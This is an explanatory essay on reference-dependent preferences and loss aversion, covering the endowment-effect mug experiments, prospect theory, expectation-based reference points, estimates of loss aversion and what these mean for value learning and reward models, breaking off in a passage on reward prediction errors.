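# Reference-dependent human preferences in value learning and welfare judgements

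## Gains, losses and the problem they pose for learning what people want

People often judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, which may be what they already own, what they are used to, or what they expected. A preference is reference-dependent when the value a person puts on the same outcome changes with the reference point. Such preferences usually come with loss aversion, which means that people give a loss more weight than a gain of equal size.

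These findings about human choice also matter to AI researchers, philosophers and welfare economists. AI researchers build systems that infer what people want from their choices and ratings, and these systems need some way to represent a value that can change even when the outcome stays the same. Philosophers and welfare economists judge whether one state of a person's life is better than another, and they have to decide whether the gains and losses between the two states count at all.

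### Owners, buyers and choosers

In a well-known experiment with coffee mugs, reported in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) randomly divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University into three groups. Sellers received a mug and stated whether they would sell it at each price on a list from $0.00 to $9.25. Buyers had no mug and stated whether they would buy one at each price. Choosers also had no mug, and at each price they chose between a mug and that sum in cash. The median valuation was $7.12 among sellers, $3.12 among choosers and $2.87 among buyers. A second run with 117 students at the University of British Columbia, with the price tags left on the mugs, gave medians of $7.00, $3.50 and $2.00 respectively.

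A single fixed value for a mug cannot explain these figures. Suppose a mug is worth exactly $4 to a student. As a seller, she keeps it at any price below $4 and sells it at any price above. As a chooser, she takes the mug at any price below $4 and the cash at any price above. Both roles offer her the same two outcomes, so at a price of $5 she goes home with $5 and no mug in either role. Students were assigned to groups at random, so sellers and choosers should have had about the same median valuation, but the sellers' median was at least double the choosers' in both runs. Buyers differ slightly because they pay with their own money and end up poorer than a chooser who takes the mug, but a difference in wealth of a few dollars is far too small to matter, and it does not affect the comparison between sellers and choosers.

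Kahneman and colleagues also tested whether the students had simply misunderstood the forms or haggled out of habit, asking high and bidding low. In four earlier experiments, the students first traded tokens, each with a stated cash value that varied from student to student. The experimenters paid out on the tokens in only two of the four experiments, and then only to a few randomly chosen traders. If ownership makes no difference to value, about half of the tokens should change hands. Trade in tokens reached 91 percent of the predicted volume, while trade in mugs, pens and binoculars under the same rules reached 31 percent. Trading did not increase with practice. In one class, where 11 mug sales were predicted per round, four successive rounds produced 4, 1, 2 and 2. In a further experiment, the experimenters drew the price at random so that nobody could gain by misstating a value. The median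 seller still asked $5.75, while the median buyer offered $2.25.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler attribute the result to loss aversion. In a later summary, *Anomalies* (1991), they point out that a seller's reference point includes the mug, so giving it up is a loss, whereas a chooser has no mug and is choosing between two gains. If the cash counts as an ordinary gain for both, the ratio of their prices roughly measures how much more the loss weighs. The ratio is about 2.3 in the first run (7.12 divided by 3.12) and exactly 2 in the second. The buyers' offers fit this explanation less well. In the first run they offered almost as much as the choosers, which suggests that spending a few dollars hardly registers as a loss, but in the second they offered little more than half as much. Simmons (2015), in *A Better Explanation Of The Endowment Effect*, rejects loss aversion altogether as the cause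 of the gap between buying and selling prices.

In another experiment from the 1991 summary, Loewenstein and Kahneman gave pens to half of a class and later offered everyone a choice between a pen and two chocolate bars. Of the students who already had a pen, 56 percent chose the pen, compared with 24 percent of the others. But when the students ranked a set of gifts by attractiveness, the pen's owners ranked it no higher than the rest of the class did. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that owning something mainly makes it more painful to give up and does little to make it more appealing. A machine that learned preferences only from the rankings would therefore miss the large effect of ownership on the students' choices.

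### From final states to gains and losses

Standard economic theory represents what a person wants with a utility function, which gives a number to each final state of her wealth, possessions and health. The value of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible final states, each multiplied by its probability. How the person reached a state does not affect its utility. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) illustrate this with a $20 bet on a coin toss. Under the standard theory, the person compares her present wealth W with an even chance of W + $20 or W − $20. They found this psychologically unrealistic, since for small sums people think about winning or losing $20 rather than about their total wealth.

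Their alternative, prospect theory, dates from 1979, and Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave it the formula that machine-learning researchers have since borrowed. It replaces the utility of final states with a value function over differences from a reference point. The function has a kink at the reference point, where gains turn into losses, and it falls more steeply on the side of losses than it rises on the side of gains, which is loss aversion. It also flattens out in both directions. Each further dollar of gain or loss matters less the farther the outcome already is from the reference point, a property the authors call diminishing sensitivity. With x for the outcome and r for the reference point, the value is

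- (x − r)^α if x is at or above r,
- −λ(r − x)^α if x is below r.

The exponent α sets how quickly sensitivity fades (at α = 1 it does not fade), and λ is the ratio of the weight on losses to the weight on gains. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. With these estimates, a gain of $100 has a value of about 57.5 and a loss of $100 has a value of about −129.5. A gain of $200 has a value of about 106, so the second $100 adds only about 48.

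The estimates come from 25 graduate students, each paid a flat $25 to spend three hours at a computer choosing between gambles and sure amounts. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the median student wanted an even chance of winning $202. In another question, the students started with an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. When the possible loss grew by $30, to $50, the median student wanted the possible win to grow by $62. The experimenters then added $70 to every outcome, so that all of them became gains. The median student now wanted only $29 more in the larger prize to make up for a $30 cut in the smaller one. The added $70 put every outcome on the same side of the reference point, but it is tiny relative to a person's total wealth, so a smooth utility function over final wealth would predict almost no change in the compensation students wanted.

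Those medians deserve some caution because they come from a small group making mostly hypothetical choices about money. *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (Healthcare Economist, 2024) lists later meta-analyses with lower estimates of λ. The reference point is even less settled. In the original theory, it is usually the status quo but sometimes an expectation, and the economist Stephen Cheung calls it poorly defined.

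The shape of the curve matters for predictions too. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of Anthony, who has $1 million, and Betty, who has $4 million. Each can either end up with $2 million for certain or take an even chance of ending up with $1 million or $4 million. If they share one utility function over wealth, they must make the same choice, because the final states are the same. According to the textbook, prospect theory predicts that Anthony will probably take his sure gain and Betty will probably gamble to avoid a sure loss. The prediction for Betty is sound, but the one for Anthony needs a stronger curve than the 1992 medians supply. With α = 0.88, an even chance of gaining $3 million is worth about 1.3 times a sure gain of $1 million, so he would gamble too. Prospect theory also has a rule for how people distort probabilities,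 and including it narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Reference dependence allows two people with the same tastes to choose differently among the same final states, but whether they do in a given case depends on the numbers.

### How a system learns what people want

Computer scientists usually describe a decision problem in terms of states and actions. A state describes how things stand at one moment, and an action takes the system from one state to the next. A reward function assigns a number to each state or step, and a planning system looks for the actions that maximize the total. The reward function expresses the designer's idea of a good outcome, which is hard to write down. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* argues that people are unlikely to specify what they want correctly by thinking hard, since even small errors in the specification can lead to bad results. Value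 learning is the proposal to have the system use evidence to infer what people want instead.

One way to learn what people want is to infer it from their behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers record what a person does and assume a model of how her reward function leads to her behaviour, for instance that she usually picks the action with the highest reward but occasionally slips. An algorithm then searches for the reward function that would make the recorded behaviour most likely. Much of this work aims at imitation and can at best match the person. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a programme in which a system would learn a utility function that captures what people care about and then pursue it more capably than they could. Errors in the learned function do more damage in this programme because the system no longer stays close to what people do.

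The assumption that value attaches to states alone is built into the form of the reward function. *What is ambitious value learning?* allows a utility function to depend on the whole history of events, but notes that rewards in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by maximising reward, typically depend only on the state. If the state records only final holdings, such a function cannot fit the mug data. Suppose that, at a price of $5, one person makes the median seller's choice one day and the median chooser's choice another. She keeps the mug as a seller, so its reward must be higher than that of $5, but she takes the cash as a chooser, so its reward must also be lower. The researcher can treat one of the choices as a mistake, or settle for an intermediate reward that misdescribes at least one of them.

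A second example from the textbook shows how the same difficulty can lead to a false conclusion about character. The twins Andy and Bobbie have identical tastes and must choose between two jobs, one with a $10,000 raise and the other with an extra day of holiday every month. They are indifferent, so they toss a coin, and Andy gets the raise and Bobbie the holidays. Later the company offers each of them $500 to swap. If their utility depends only on final states, both should accept, since they liked the jobs equally and would now be $500 better off. Prospect theory predicts that both refuse, Andy because he would lose the money and Bobbie because he would lose the days off. An algorithm that fitted a reward function over jobs and income to the refusals alone would attribute a taste for money to Andy and a taste for leisure to Bobbie, although only the coin toss led to their different choices.

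Developers of language models rely more on ratings than on observed behaviour. They show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. From many such judgements they train a reward model, a learned function that predicts human ratings or comparisons of a system's outputs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer to a prompt has a score R and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

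σ(R(A) − R(B)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives about 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. The developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is named after this second stage.

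In this set-up, an answer's score depends only on the answer and its prompt. The formula omits what the rater expected before reading and how good the previous answers were, unless the developers put that information into the prompt. The scores also have no natural zero. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences, because the formula uses only differences between scores. Comparisons fitted in this way therefore do not supply the level at which gains turn into losses, which prospect theory needs.

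### A running example

A simple case with numbers makes it easier to follow what happens when such preferences meet a learning system or a judgement about welfare. A person has a living standard x, which starts at 10. In each period she receives two things. The first is the living standard itself, which counts as x; this is her level utility, the value of an outcome apart from any comparison. The second is a gain–loss term, which depends on the difference between x and her reference point r. Her total for the period is

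- x + (x − r) if x is at or above r,
- x + 2.25(x − r) if x is below r.

Her reference point r is her living standard in the previous period. As long as her living standard stays at 10, r is also 10, the gain–loss term is zero and she receives 10 per period. After any change, r catches up one period later. This is the simplest form of adaptation, the movement of the reference point towards the level a person has been living at.

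The example departs from prospect theory by adding level utility. The 1992 value function covers only gains and losses, and a person who cared only about those would be indifferent between a steady 10 and a steady 5. The example also sets α to 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple and removes diminishing sensitivity. The 2.25 is Tversky and Kahneman's median for gambles over money. It may not hold for a whole standard of living, and real people may not adapt in a single period.

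Anyone who wants a machine to act on this person's behalf must first decide how to represent what she wants. A reward function that depends on x alone leaves out part of her valuation, and one that includes r has to keep track of her past. An observer sees her choices or ratings but not r or the weight she puts on losses, and has to infer both, along with her level utility, from the same data. Even a perfect account of her choices would not settle how the machine should use it. The textbook that tells of Anthony and Betty acknowledges that prospect theory predicts human decisions better than utility theory does, but it bases its artificial agents on utility theory because a better match to human choices need not be a better basis for an agent's own decisions. That is defensible if the extra weight on losses is a mistake in how people choose. But if a loss makes her life worse by more than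 an equal gain improves it, a machine that ignored the difference would serve her badly. The choice between the two theories therefore depends on whether her gains and losses are part of her welfare at all.

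## What sets the reference point, and how strong the effect is

In the running example, the person's reference point was her living standard in the previous period. Economists have proposed several other rules, and the choice of rule changes what the same event is worth to her. Suppose her living standard falls from 10 to 6 and stays there. She knew about the fall long in advance, she had set herself a goal of 8, and her neighbours live at 7. The table shows her total for the first two periods after the fall under five rules, with λ at 2.25 as before.

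| Rule for the reference point | r in the first period | Total, first period | Total, second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her living standard in the previous period | 10 | −3 | 6 |
| What she expected | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Her average over the last four periods | 10 | −3 | −0.75 |
| Her goal | 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Her neighbours' living standard | 7 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

In the first period the totals differ by up to 9 points, although her living standard itself has fallen by only 4.

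### Possessions, recent income, neighbours and targets

The oldest rule sets r to what a person has now. It predicts that ownership matters at once, even to someone who received the object a minute ago, and the mug experiments confirm this. But Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, point out that students who receive a mug probably also expect to keep it, so those experiments fit a rule based on expectations equally well. The two rules make different predictions when people expect a change. An employee who was counting on a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 has more money than before, but she is likely to see this as a loss. The possessions rule also can't explain feelings of loss when there is nothing to own. For example, it implies that a person who misses a concert she expected to attend feels no different from someone who never expected to go.

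A slower-moving rule sets r to an average of recent levels. *Reference-Dependent Job Search* (DellaVigna, Lindner and colleagues, 2016) applied it to unemployed people in Hungary. The Japanese review *参照点依存ジョブ・サーチ* (2018) describes the model, in which r is a person's average income over the past N periods, she spends whatever she receives, and the gain–loss term has the same weight as level utility, as in the running example. Someone who has just lost her job has an income well below her reference point, so she searches hard for work. She searches less as she gets used to the lower income, more as a cut in benefits approaches, and less again once she is used to the new level.

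The standard model of job search does not explain the decline after the cut. It predicts that people are least likely to leave unemployment when their benefits begin, and that the rate rises gradually from there. It gives no reason for effort to fall again once benefits have settled at a lower level. The published version, *Reference-Dependent Job Search* (2017), reports that its model fits the rates at which people left unemployment substantially better than plausible versions of the standard model, including one with habit formation, in which past consumption raises the need for present consumption. It also estimates that the reference point adjusts slowly.

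A follow-up study gives less clear support for reference dependence. In *Evidence on Job Search Models from a Survey of Unemployed Workers*, DellaVigna, Heining and colleagues questioned 6,349 recipients of unemployment benefits in Germany twice a week for four months. Search effort was flat at first, rose until benefits ran out and then fell. A model with reference dependence captured this well, but so did one in which searching becomes harder or easier the longer a person is out of work, so the rise and fall around the end of benefits doesn't show which model is right. The flat start also differs from the early decline reported in the Hungarian study.

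Other people's outcomes may also serve as the reference point. Langtry (2022), in *Keeping up with "The Joneses*, writes person i's reference point as

rᵢ = αᵢ (gᵢ₁x₁ + gᵢ₂x₂ + … + gᵢₙxₙ),

where xⱼ is what person j consumes, the weights gᵢⱼ add up to one and show whom she compares herself with, and αᵢ is the strength of the comparison. Under this rule, her valuation of her own life drops when a friend buys a bigger house, even if her possessions, her past and her expectations have not changed. The rule also implies that some skilled workers will accept lower pay at a less productive firm in order to earn more than their colleagues. Langtry notes that studies of Danish, Austrian and Portuguese data find only a moderate correlation, roughly 0.4 to 0.6, between the quality of workers and that of their firms. The model is consistent with that figure, but Langtry does not test it against other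 explanations, and there are many other reasons why a good worker might stay at a mediocre firm.

When a goal or official norm sets the reference point, r stays at a stated number until somebody revises it. Behaviour that clusters at that number is a sign of this. *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence* (Reck and Seibold, 2023) shows that German workers retire at the official retirement age far more often than financial incentives can explain. Studies of New York taxi drivers, beginning with Camerer and colleagues (1997), found that drivers who had earned more early in the day stopped sooner, as if working towards a daily income target.

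If drivers stopped whenever they reached a fixed target, such as $200, higher fares would always mean shorter days, which is implausible. Other workers who choose their own hours work more when they expect higher pay. Stadium vendors were more likely to turn up on days when they could expect to earn more, and bicycle messengers signed up for more shifts when experimenters raised their commission. Kőszegi and Rabin reconcile this with the evidence on drivers by making the target equal to the income the worker expected. A driver who expects a busy holiday has a higher target that day, so she is no more inclined to go home early. But if she has an unexpectedly good morning, she is ahead of her target and further earnings count for less.

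### Expectations and the plans that create them

Kőszegi and Rabin begin with an ordinary utility function m, which gives the level utility of an outcome. They add a gain–loss term that they calculate from the same function. For an outcome c and a reference point r,

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r)).

In the simplest version, μ multiplies a gain by η and a loss by ηλ, where η (eta) is the weight of the gain–loss term relative to level utility. The running example has m(x) = x, η = 1 and λ = 2.25. When an outcome has several dimensions, such as shoes and money, the person evaluates the gain or loss in each one separately and adds the results. A loss of money therefore gets the extra weight even when it comes with a gain in shoes.

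The reference point is what the person recently believed about the outcome, from the time she first thought about the decision until shortly before the outcome arrives. It leaves out her latest beliefs because she can still feel a loss after she has learned to expect it. Someone who learns five minutes beforehand that a long-expected $100 will not come adjusts her beliefs immediately, but she still feels the loss five minutes later. If she was uncertain, she compares the outcome with each possibility and weights the comparisons by their probabilities. Suppose she expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and receives $50. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, her gain–loss term is half of a $50 gain minus 2.25 times half of a $50 loss, or 25 − 56.25 = −31.25. Kőszegi and Rabin say they know of no evidence on whether disappointment outweighs relief in this way.

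The model must also explain where expectations come from. What a person expects depends on what she plans to do, but what she wants to do depends on what she expects. Kőszegi and Rabin resolve this circularity by assuming that people predict their own behaviour correctly. The lecture slides *4 Expectations Based Ref Points* from Duke University (2024) give the order of events. A person first makes a plan for every situation she might face, and the plan's possible outcomes, with their probabilities, become her reference point. She then learns which situation she is in and decides whether to follow the plan. The plan is a personal equilibrium if, with that reference point, she never prefers to depart from it.

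A shopper gets level utility equal to $100 from a pair of shoes and knows that the price will be $120. If she plans to buy them and does, she gets exactly what she expected, so her total is 100 − 120 = −20. If she backs out of that plan, she loses the shoes she expected to have (−2.25 × 100 = −225) and keeps $120 she expected to spend (+120), for a total of −105, so she buys. If she instead plans not to buy, staying at home is worth 0. Buying would bring the same −20 in level utility, a gain of 100 in shoes and a loss of 2.25 × 120 = 270 in money, for a total of −190, so she stays at home. She would follow through on either plan, so an observer could see the same woman with the same tastes buy the shoes or stay at home.

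At a price of $200, her only possible plan is not to buy. If she planned to buy, going through with it would give her −100, while backing out would give −225 + 200 = −25. She would back out, and because she can predict this, she could not have expected to buy. The theory therefore requires a plan to be optimal given the expectations it creates. Without that condition, it could explain almost any choice by assuming a suitable expectation, even one the person had no reason to hold. With these weights, both plans are possible at prices between about $62 and $162. Below that range she always buys, and above it she never does.

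When there are several plans that she would carry out if she expected to, Kőszegi and Rabin assume she picks the one with the highest expected total utility, which they call the preferred personal equilibrium. At $120, planning not to buy gives her 0 instead of −20, so she doesn't buy. In general, she buys if the price is below $100. So when nothing is uncertain, she behaves as if she cared only about level utility. A learning system that observed only well-planned purchases at known prices would not detect her loss aversion, however strong it was.

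A shopper's expectations can change the most she will pay for a pair of shoes, even if the shoes are always worth $100 to her. Suppose she is unsure whether they will be free or cost far more than she would ever pay, and then unexpectedly finds them at a price in between. If she had put the chance of free shoes at 10 percent, she will pay up to about $65. If she had put it at 90 percent, she will pay up to about $96, because she has come to count on having them. Kőszegi and Rabin call this the attachment effect. An opposing comparison effect lowers her limit when she expected a lower price. If she was sure of paying $60 and the price turns out higher, she will pay up to about $123, but if she was sure of paying $20, she will pay only up to about $108.

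### Experiments on expectations

An experimenter can test the expectations rule by changing what people expect while leaving their possessions and past income alone. Early experiments by Abeler and colleagues, Ericson and Fuster, and Gill and Prowse supported the rule, but later ones by Heffetz and List, Gneezy and colleagues and others found weaker or contradictory effects. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, suggest that the conflict arises from an assumption common to all these tests, that everyone is loss-averse. Some people give gains more weight than losses (λ below 1), and the rule predicts that they react in the opposite direction from loss-averse people. The average effect across both groups can therefore be near zero even if the rule is right.

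They ran two experiments with 1,524 people in total, each time estimating a person's λ before changing her expectations. In one, 500 people recruited at the University of California, San Diego said how many rows of blurry Greek text they would transcribe. They had a 50 percent chance of earning 20 cents per row, and otherwise would get a fixed sum of either nothing or $20. In the low condition, the chance of getting nothing was 45 percent and the chance of getting $20 was 5 percent. In the high condition, these two probabilities were reversed.

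The fixed sum does not affect what an extra row earns, so a person without reference dependence should choose the same number of rows in both conditions. An extra row is worth 10 cents to her on average. Under the expectations rule, a loss-averse person in the high condition has $20 in mind and works harder to avoid falling too far short of it. In the version of the model used here, a person with λ = 2.25 values the extra row at 15 cents in the high condition and 5 cents in the low one. For a person with λ = 0.5, the values are 8 cents and 12 cents.

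People offered about 26 percent more effort in the high condition, and the increase was larger for those with a higher estimated λ, although the correlation was only 0.18. People with λ below 1 were predicted to work less in the high condition, but on average they worked slightly more.

In the other experiment, 1,024 people at the University of Bonn each received one of two small objects, such as a thermos or a picnic mat, and could swap it for the other. In one condition, the participant's choice was final. In the other, if she chose to keep her object, there was a 50 percent chance that the experimenters would swap it anyway. A loss-averse person should be more willing to swap in the second condition, because trying to keep her object leaves her unsure which one she will take home, and agreeing to swap removes that uncertainty. The overall swap rate was 38 percent in each condition. However,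 people with higher λ were more willing to swap in the second condition than in the first, and people with low λ were less willing, as the rule predicts.

Rules based only on possessions or past income predict that expectations affect no one's choices, so both experiments are evidence against them as complete explanations. The support for the expectations rule is still modest. In the swapping experiment, the condition and the estimated λ together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in choices, and the effect changed sign at a λ of around 1.5 instead of the predicted 1. Campos-Mercade and colleagues accept that measurement error may not fully explain these results and that the status quo, attention and other influences may matter too.

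### Similar patterns with other causes

Some behaviour that looks reference-dependent has a different source, and a system that confuses the two will predict wrongly when circumstances change. Diminishing marginal utility is the easiest to confuse with loss aversion. Each extra unit is worth less the more a person already has, so a loss from any level hurts more than an equal gain helps. For small changes the difference is slight. If a living standard x were worth √x, a fall from 10 to 9 would reduce its value by only about 1.05 times as much as a rise from 10 to 11 would increase it. Diminishing marginal utility also doesn't depend on how a person reached their current level, so two people at 10 would value it equally even if one had just come up from 5 and the other down from 15. In the running example, by contrast, the first would receive 15 in that period and the second −1.25.

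The two can even have opposite effects. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a person who expects a quart less water than she needs to survive. An extra quart would please her far more than losing one would distress her, however heavily her gain–loss term weights losses.

Satiation means that a person wants less of something because she has recently had enough of it. Suppose two diners with the same appetite have each eaten three slices of pizza, but one had expected three and the other five. They will be equally keen on a fourth slice if only satiation matters, but the one who expected five will be keener if expectations matter too. A few hours without food will restore both appetites, whatever the diners expect for dinner.

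A change in taste changes the level utility itself. Someone who returns from a year in Japan with a liking for green tea will choose it over coffee in any café, whether or not she expected to find it there. Ownership had a different effect in the pen experiment from the previous section. It changed the students' choices but not their rankings, whereas a new taste for pens would have changed both.

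### How much more a loss weighs

The largest survey of the evidence puts the average λ at 1.955, a little below Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25, with a 95 percent probability that the true average lies between 1.82 and 2.10. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields, published between 1992 and 2017. Few features of the studies were strongly related to the size of the estimates. Healthcare Economist reports lower figures from two smaller surveys. One, based on 17 studies of monetary gambles, found 1.31, and the other, based on 33 studies of brand choice, found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model.

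These figures are hard to compare because λ means different things in different models. In Tversky and Kahneman's formula, it multiplies the whole value of a loss. In Kőszegi and Rabin's, it multiplies only the gain–loss term. Their model also includes level utility, which treats gains and losses alike, so the observed ratio of losses to gains is smaller than λ. In the running example, a one-unit loss lowers utility by 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 and a one-unit gain raises it by 1 + 1 = 2, so the observed ratio is about 1.6. To produce an observed ratio of 1.955 with η = 1, the λ inside the gain–loss term would have to be about 2.9. Anyone who copies a published λ into a reward function has to check which definition it uses.

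People also vary widely around the average. In the transcription experiment, Campos-Mercade and colleagues found a mean λ of 1.65, measured inside the gain–loss term, and 29 percent of their estimates were below 1. In the swapping experiment the mean was 1.49, with 24 percent below 1. Some of this spread is noise. By the usual statistical standard, only 39 percent of people in the transcription experiment were clearly loss-averse and 11 percent clearly gain-seeking, and the other half could have been either. But the estimates also predicted how people later responded to a change in expectations, which noise alone would not have done. Campos-Mercade and colleagues also cite Chapman and colleagues (2024), who found that an average of 22 percent of participants in earlier laboratory studies were gain-seeking, and as many as 59 percent in samples of the general population. Students, who supply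 much of the laboratory evidence, may therefore be more loss-averse than the people a widely used system would serve.

Few researchers dispute that reference-dependent behaviour is common. Reck and Seibold cite experiments around the world by Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) and field studies of taxi drivers, taxpayers, house sales and retirement. Researchers disagree about whether loss aversion causes the behaviour, most sharply over the gap between buying and selling prices. Plott and Zeiler (2005) ran a version of the buying and selling experiment in which the gap did not appear, and suggested that participants' misconceptions and the experimental procedures might produce it. The economist John List found that the effect was statistically insignificant among experienced sports card collectors and much smaller than among beginners.

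Kőszegi and Rabin reply that both results fit loss aversion if the reference point is what people expect. Plott and Zeiler's procedure may have stopped people from expecting to keep an object they owned, and experienced collectors expect to pass on much of what they acquire. A merchant who expects to sell her stock does not feel the sale as a loss of goods, but she may well feel a failed sale as a loss of money. The reply is reasonable, but it was made after the results were known, and nobody measured what the participants in either study expected.

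Another objection, harder to answer by moving the reference point, is that people's reluctance to sell a mug and their reluctance to accept a risky bet may not come from one trait. If they did, people who showed one should tend to show the other. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap*, reports that Chapman and colleagues found no correlation between the two in large representative samples. Earlier studies found correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 between measures of this kind. Campos-Mercade and colleagues compared work decisions with gambles and found a correlation of only 0.09. A person's λ for gambles also did not predict how they responded to changed expectations about work.

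Several explanations of the price gap do not rely on loss aversion. In the Cautious Utility model, for instance, people are unsure how to trade one good against another, so they state a cautious price whether they are buying or selling. Charles-Cadogan keeps loss aversion but lets λ vary with the size of the gains and losses, because a fixed λ gives no reason to expect a smaller gap in large or familiar transactions. That proposal is purely theoretical so far. Loss aversion may still be real, but the weak correlations make it risky for a system to measure λ once, in a convenient task, and apply it to the rest of a person's life as a fixed trait.

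### What a learner has to treat as unknown

A system that infers preferences cannot treat the reference point as known. Experiments support expectations as the reference point, but in particular settings they also support possessions, recent income and official norms, and the same person may combine several of these. Even if expectations set the reference point, someone has to decide when a person first began to think about a choice and which outcomes she treats as separate. Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of two nearly identical brands of orange juice. Most people who expected six ounces of one brand would surely accept eight ounces of the other instead. But if the model treats the brands as separate dimensions, it predicts that a typical loss-averse shopper would refuse, because the loss of the first brand would outweigh the gain of the second.

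The speed of adaptation is just as uncertain. Campos-Mercade and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that reference points move rapidly, while the Hungarian job seekers seemed to adjust slowly. For the person whose living standard fell from 10 to 6, the gain–loss term subtracts a total of 9 points before she adapts if her reference point is last period's level, but 22.5 if it is her average over the last four periods.

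The value of λ differs between people and, for the same person, between kinds of decision. It is also hard to separate from the reference point. Suppose a system knows that she is at 6 and that her gain–loss term is −4.5. Her reference point could be 8 with a λ of 2.25, or 10 with a λ of 1.125. If her living standard rose to 9, she would be 1 unit above her reference point in the first case and 1 unit below it in the second.

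## Whether the brain values states or only changes

A system that tries to recover the level utility of the person in the running example assumes that she has one. A five-step argument casts doubt on this assumption, drawing on the work of Paul Glimcher, a neuroscientist who studies economic choice.

1. The senses report how a stimulus differs from its background, not how strong it is.
2. Receptors in the eyes, ears and skin discard the absolute intensity, and the brain cannot get it back.
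3. Neurons that track the value of rewards also measure it from a reference point.
4. The brain therefore cannot directly encode a value for the absolute intensity of anything a person senses.
5. People's choices also change with the wording of their options, so it is unclear in what sense they want any state of the world, or what an AI should take them to want.

### What the senses keep

The first step is largely right. A white shirt can reflect a hundred times as much light in sunshine as indoors, but it looks white in both places because the eye responds mainly to differences from the surrounding light. People also stop feeling their clothes soon after they dress. Exceptions include the few people who can name a musical note without hearing another first.

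The second step claims too much. Anyone can tell a sunny street from a lamplit room, so the receptors don't discard all information about the light level. The visual system mostly discounts the lighting, which brings its estimate closer to the share of light that the shirt reflects, a lasting property of the shirt. In this case, comparison with the background helps the brain represent a state of the world.

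The fourth step would not follow even if the first three were sound. People care whether they have $2 or $2 million in the bank, although no receptor detects a bank balance. They care whether their partner loves them, which they can only infer from many small signs. People can also work out their current state by adding up changes. Someone who remembers that her living standard was 10 and notices a fall of 4 can work out that it is now 6. A defender of the argument can still make a narrower claim, that one well-studied mechanism for valuing sensations cannot carry absolute intensity. That claim usefully constrains theories of motivation, but it leaves open whether people value states in some other way.

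### Neurons whose response depends on the alternatives

The third step rests on recordings from regions such as the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes where some neurons' activity varies with the value of an offered reward. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) reviews this evidence. In an early study by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad later found more stable responses, but according to Hayden and Niv, most studies have found that responses depend on the alternatives.

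Some neurons in this region respond linearly to value, but the slope of the response can depend on the range of values on offer. Neuroscientists call this range adaptation. Suppose a neuron can fire at most 40 times a second. If a monkey's offers range from 0 to 4 drops of juice, the neuron could fire 10 more times a second for each extra drop. If they range from 0 to 8 drops, it could fire only 5 more times per drop. A rate of 20 would then mean two drops in the first case and four in the second. The level of value therefore can't be read from the firing rate alone, but a part of the brain that also had information about the range could recover it.

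Hayden and Niv argue, more radically, that the brain may not compute values for most choices, where a value is a single number that expresses the worth of any good on one common scale. To them, a response that depends on the alternatives looks like the result of a comparison, which would leave open what the brain compared. When researchers present two offers one after the other, activity after the second tends to follow the difference between them. Other neurons in the same region fire less as value rises, and most show no relation to value.

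People could also choose without such numbers. With the priority heuristic, a person compares the options on one feature and moves on to the next only if the first doesn't settle the choice. Hayden and Niv point out that this rule reproduces many of the choice patterns behind prospect theory. A learner can likewise adjust its tendencies to act without storing what each action is worth. In their example, four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, and a learner ends up always taking the third. Its final weights might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. You couldn't tell from these weights that the fourth action was as good as the third, or that the second was better than the first.

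An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, which Hayden and Niv cite, produced a similar pattern in people. Participants learned which of two options brought a reward more often, and separately which of two others brought a punishment less often. When they later chose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to choose the punishing one. This would not make sense if they had learned each option's value on a common scale. They could have learned only which option to pick in each pair, but they could also have valued each option relative to its own pair, so the result does not show that they computed no values.

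The brain may still need some measure of level even if Hayden and Niv are right. They describe a learning system, which they say neuroscientists have linked to the brain, in which one part adjusts the tendencies to act and the other estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. Both parts depend on a reward signal. Hayden and Niv also accept that the brain can calculate values when it has to. Walasek and Brown (2023) go further in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*. They propose that there is no universal value scale, and that people can compare options only with respect to some more specific value, which may reflect their current goals. If so, a system that combined a person's income, health and friendships into one number would impose a scale that the person doesn't have.

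### Prediction errors and the levels behind them

Much of the evidence that the brain responds to changes concerns the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward a person receives and the reward she expected. Beggs (2015), in *Reference Points and Learning*, starts from a standard model in which the prediction W moves part of the way towards each new reward R:

new W = W + a(R − W).

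The learning rate a lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the person in the running example expects 10 and her living standard falls permanently to 6. If a is 0.5, the first prediction error is −4 and her expectation drops to 8. The next errors are −2 and −1, and her expectation falls to 7 and then 6.5. The errors behave like a gain–loss term with a slowly adapting reference point.

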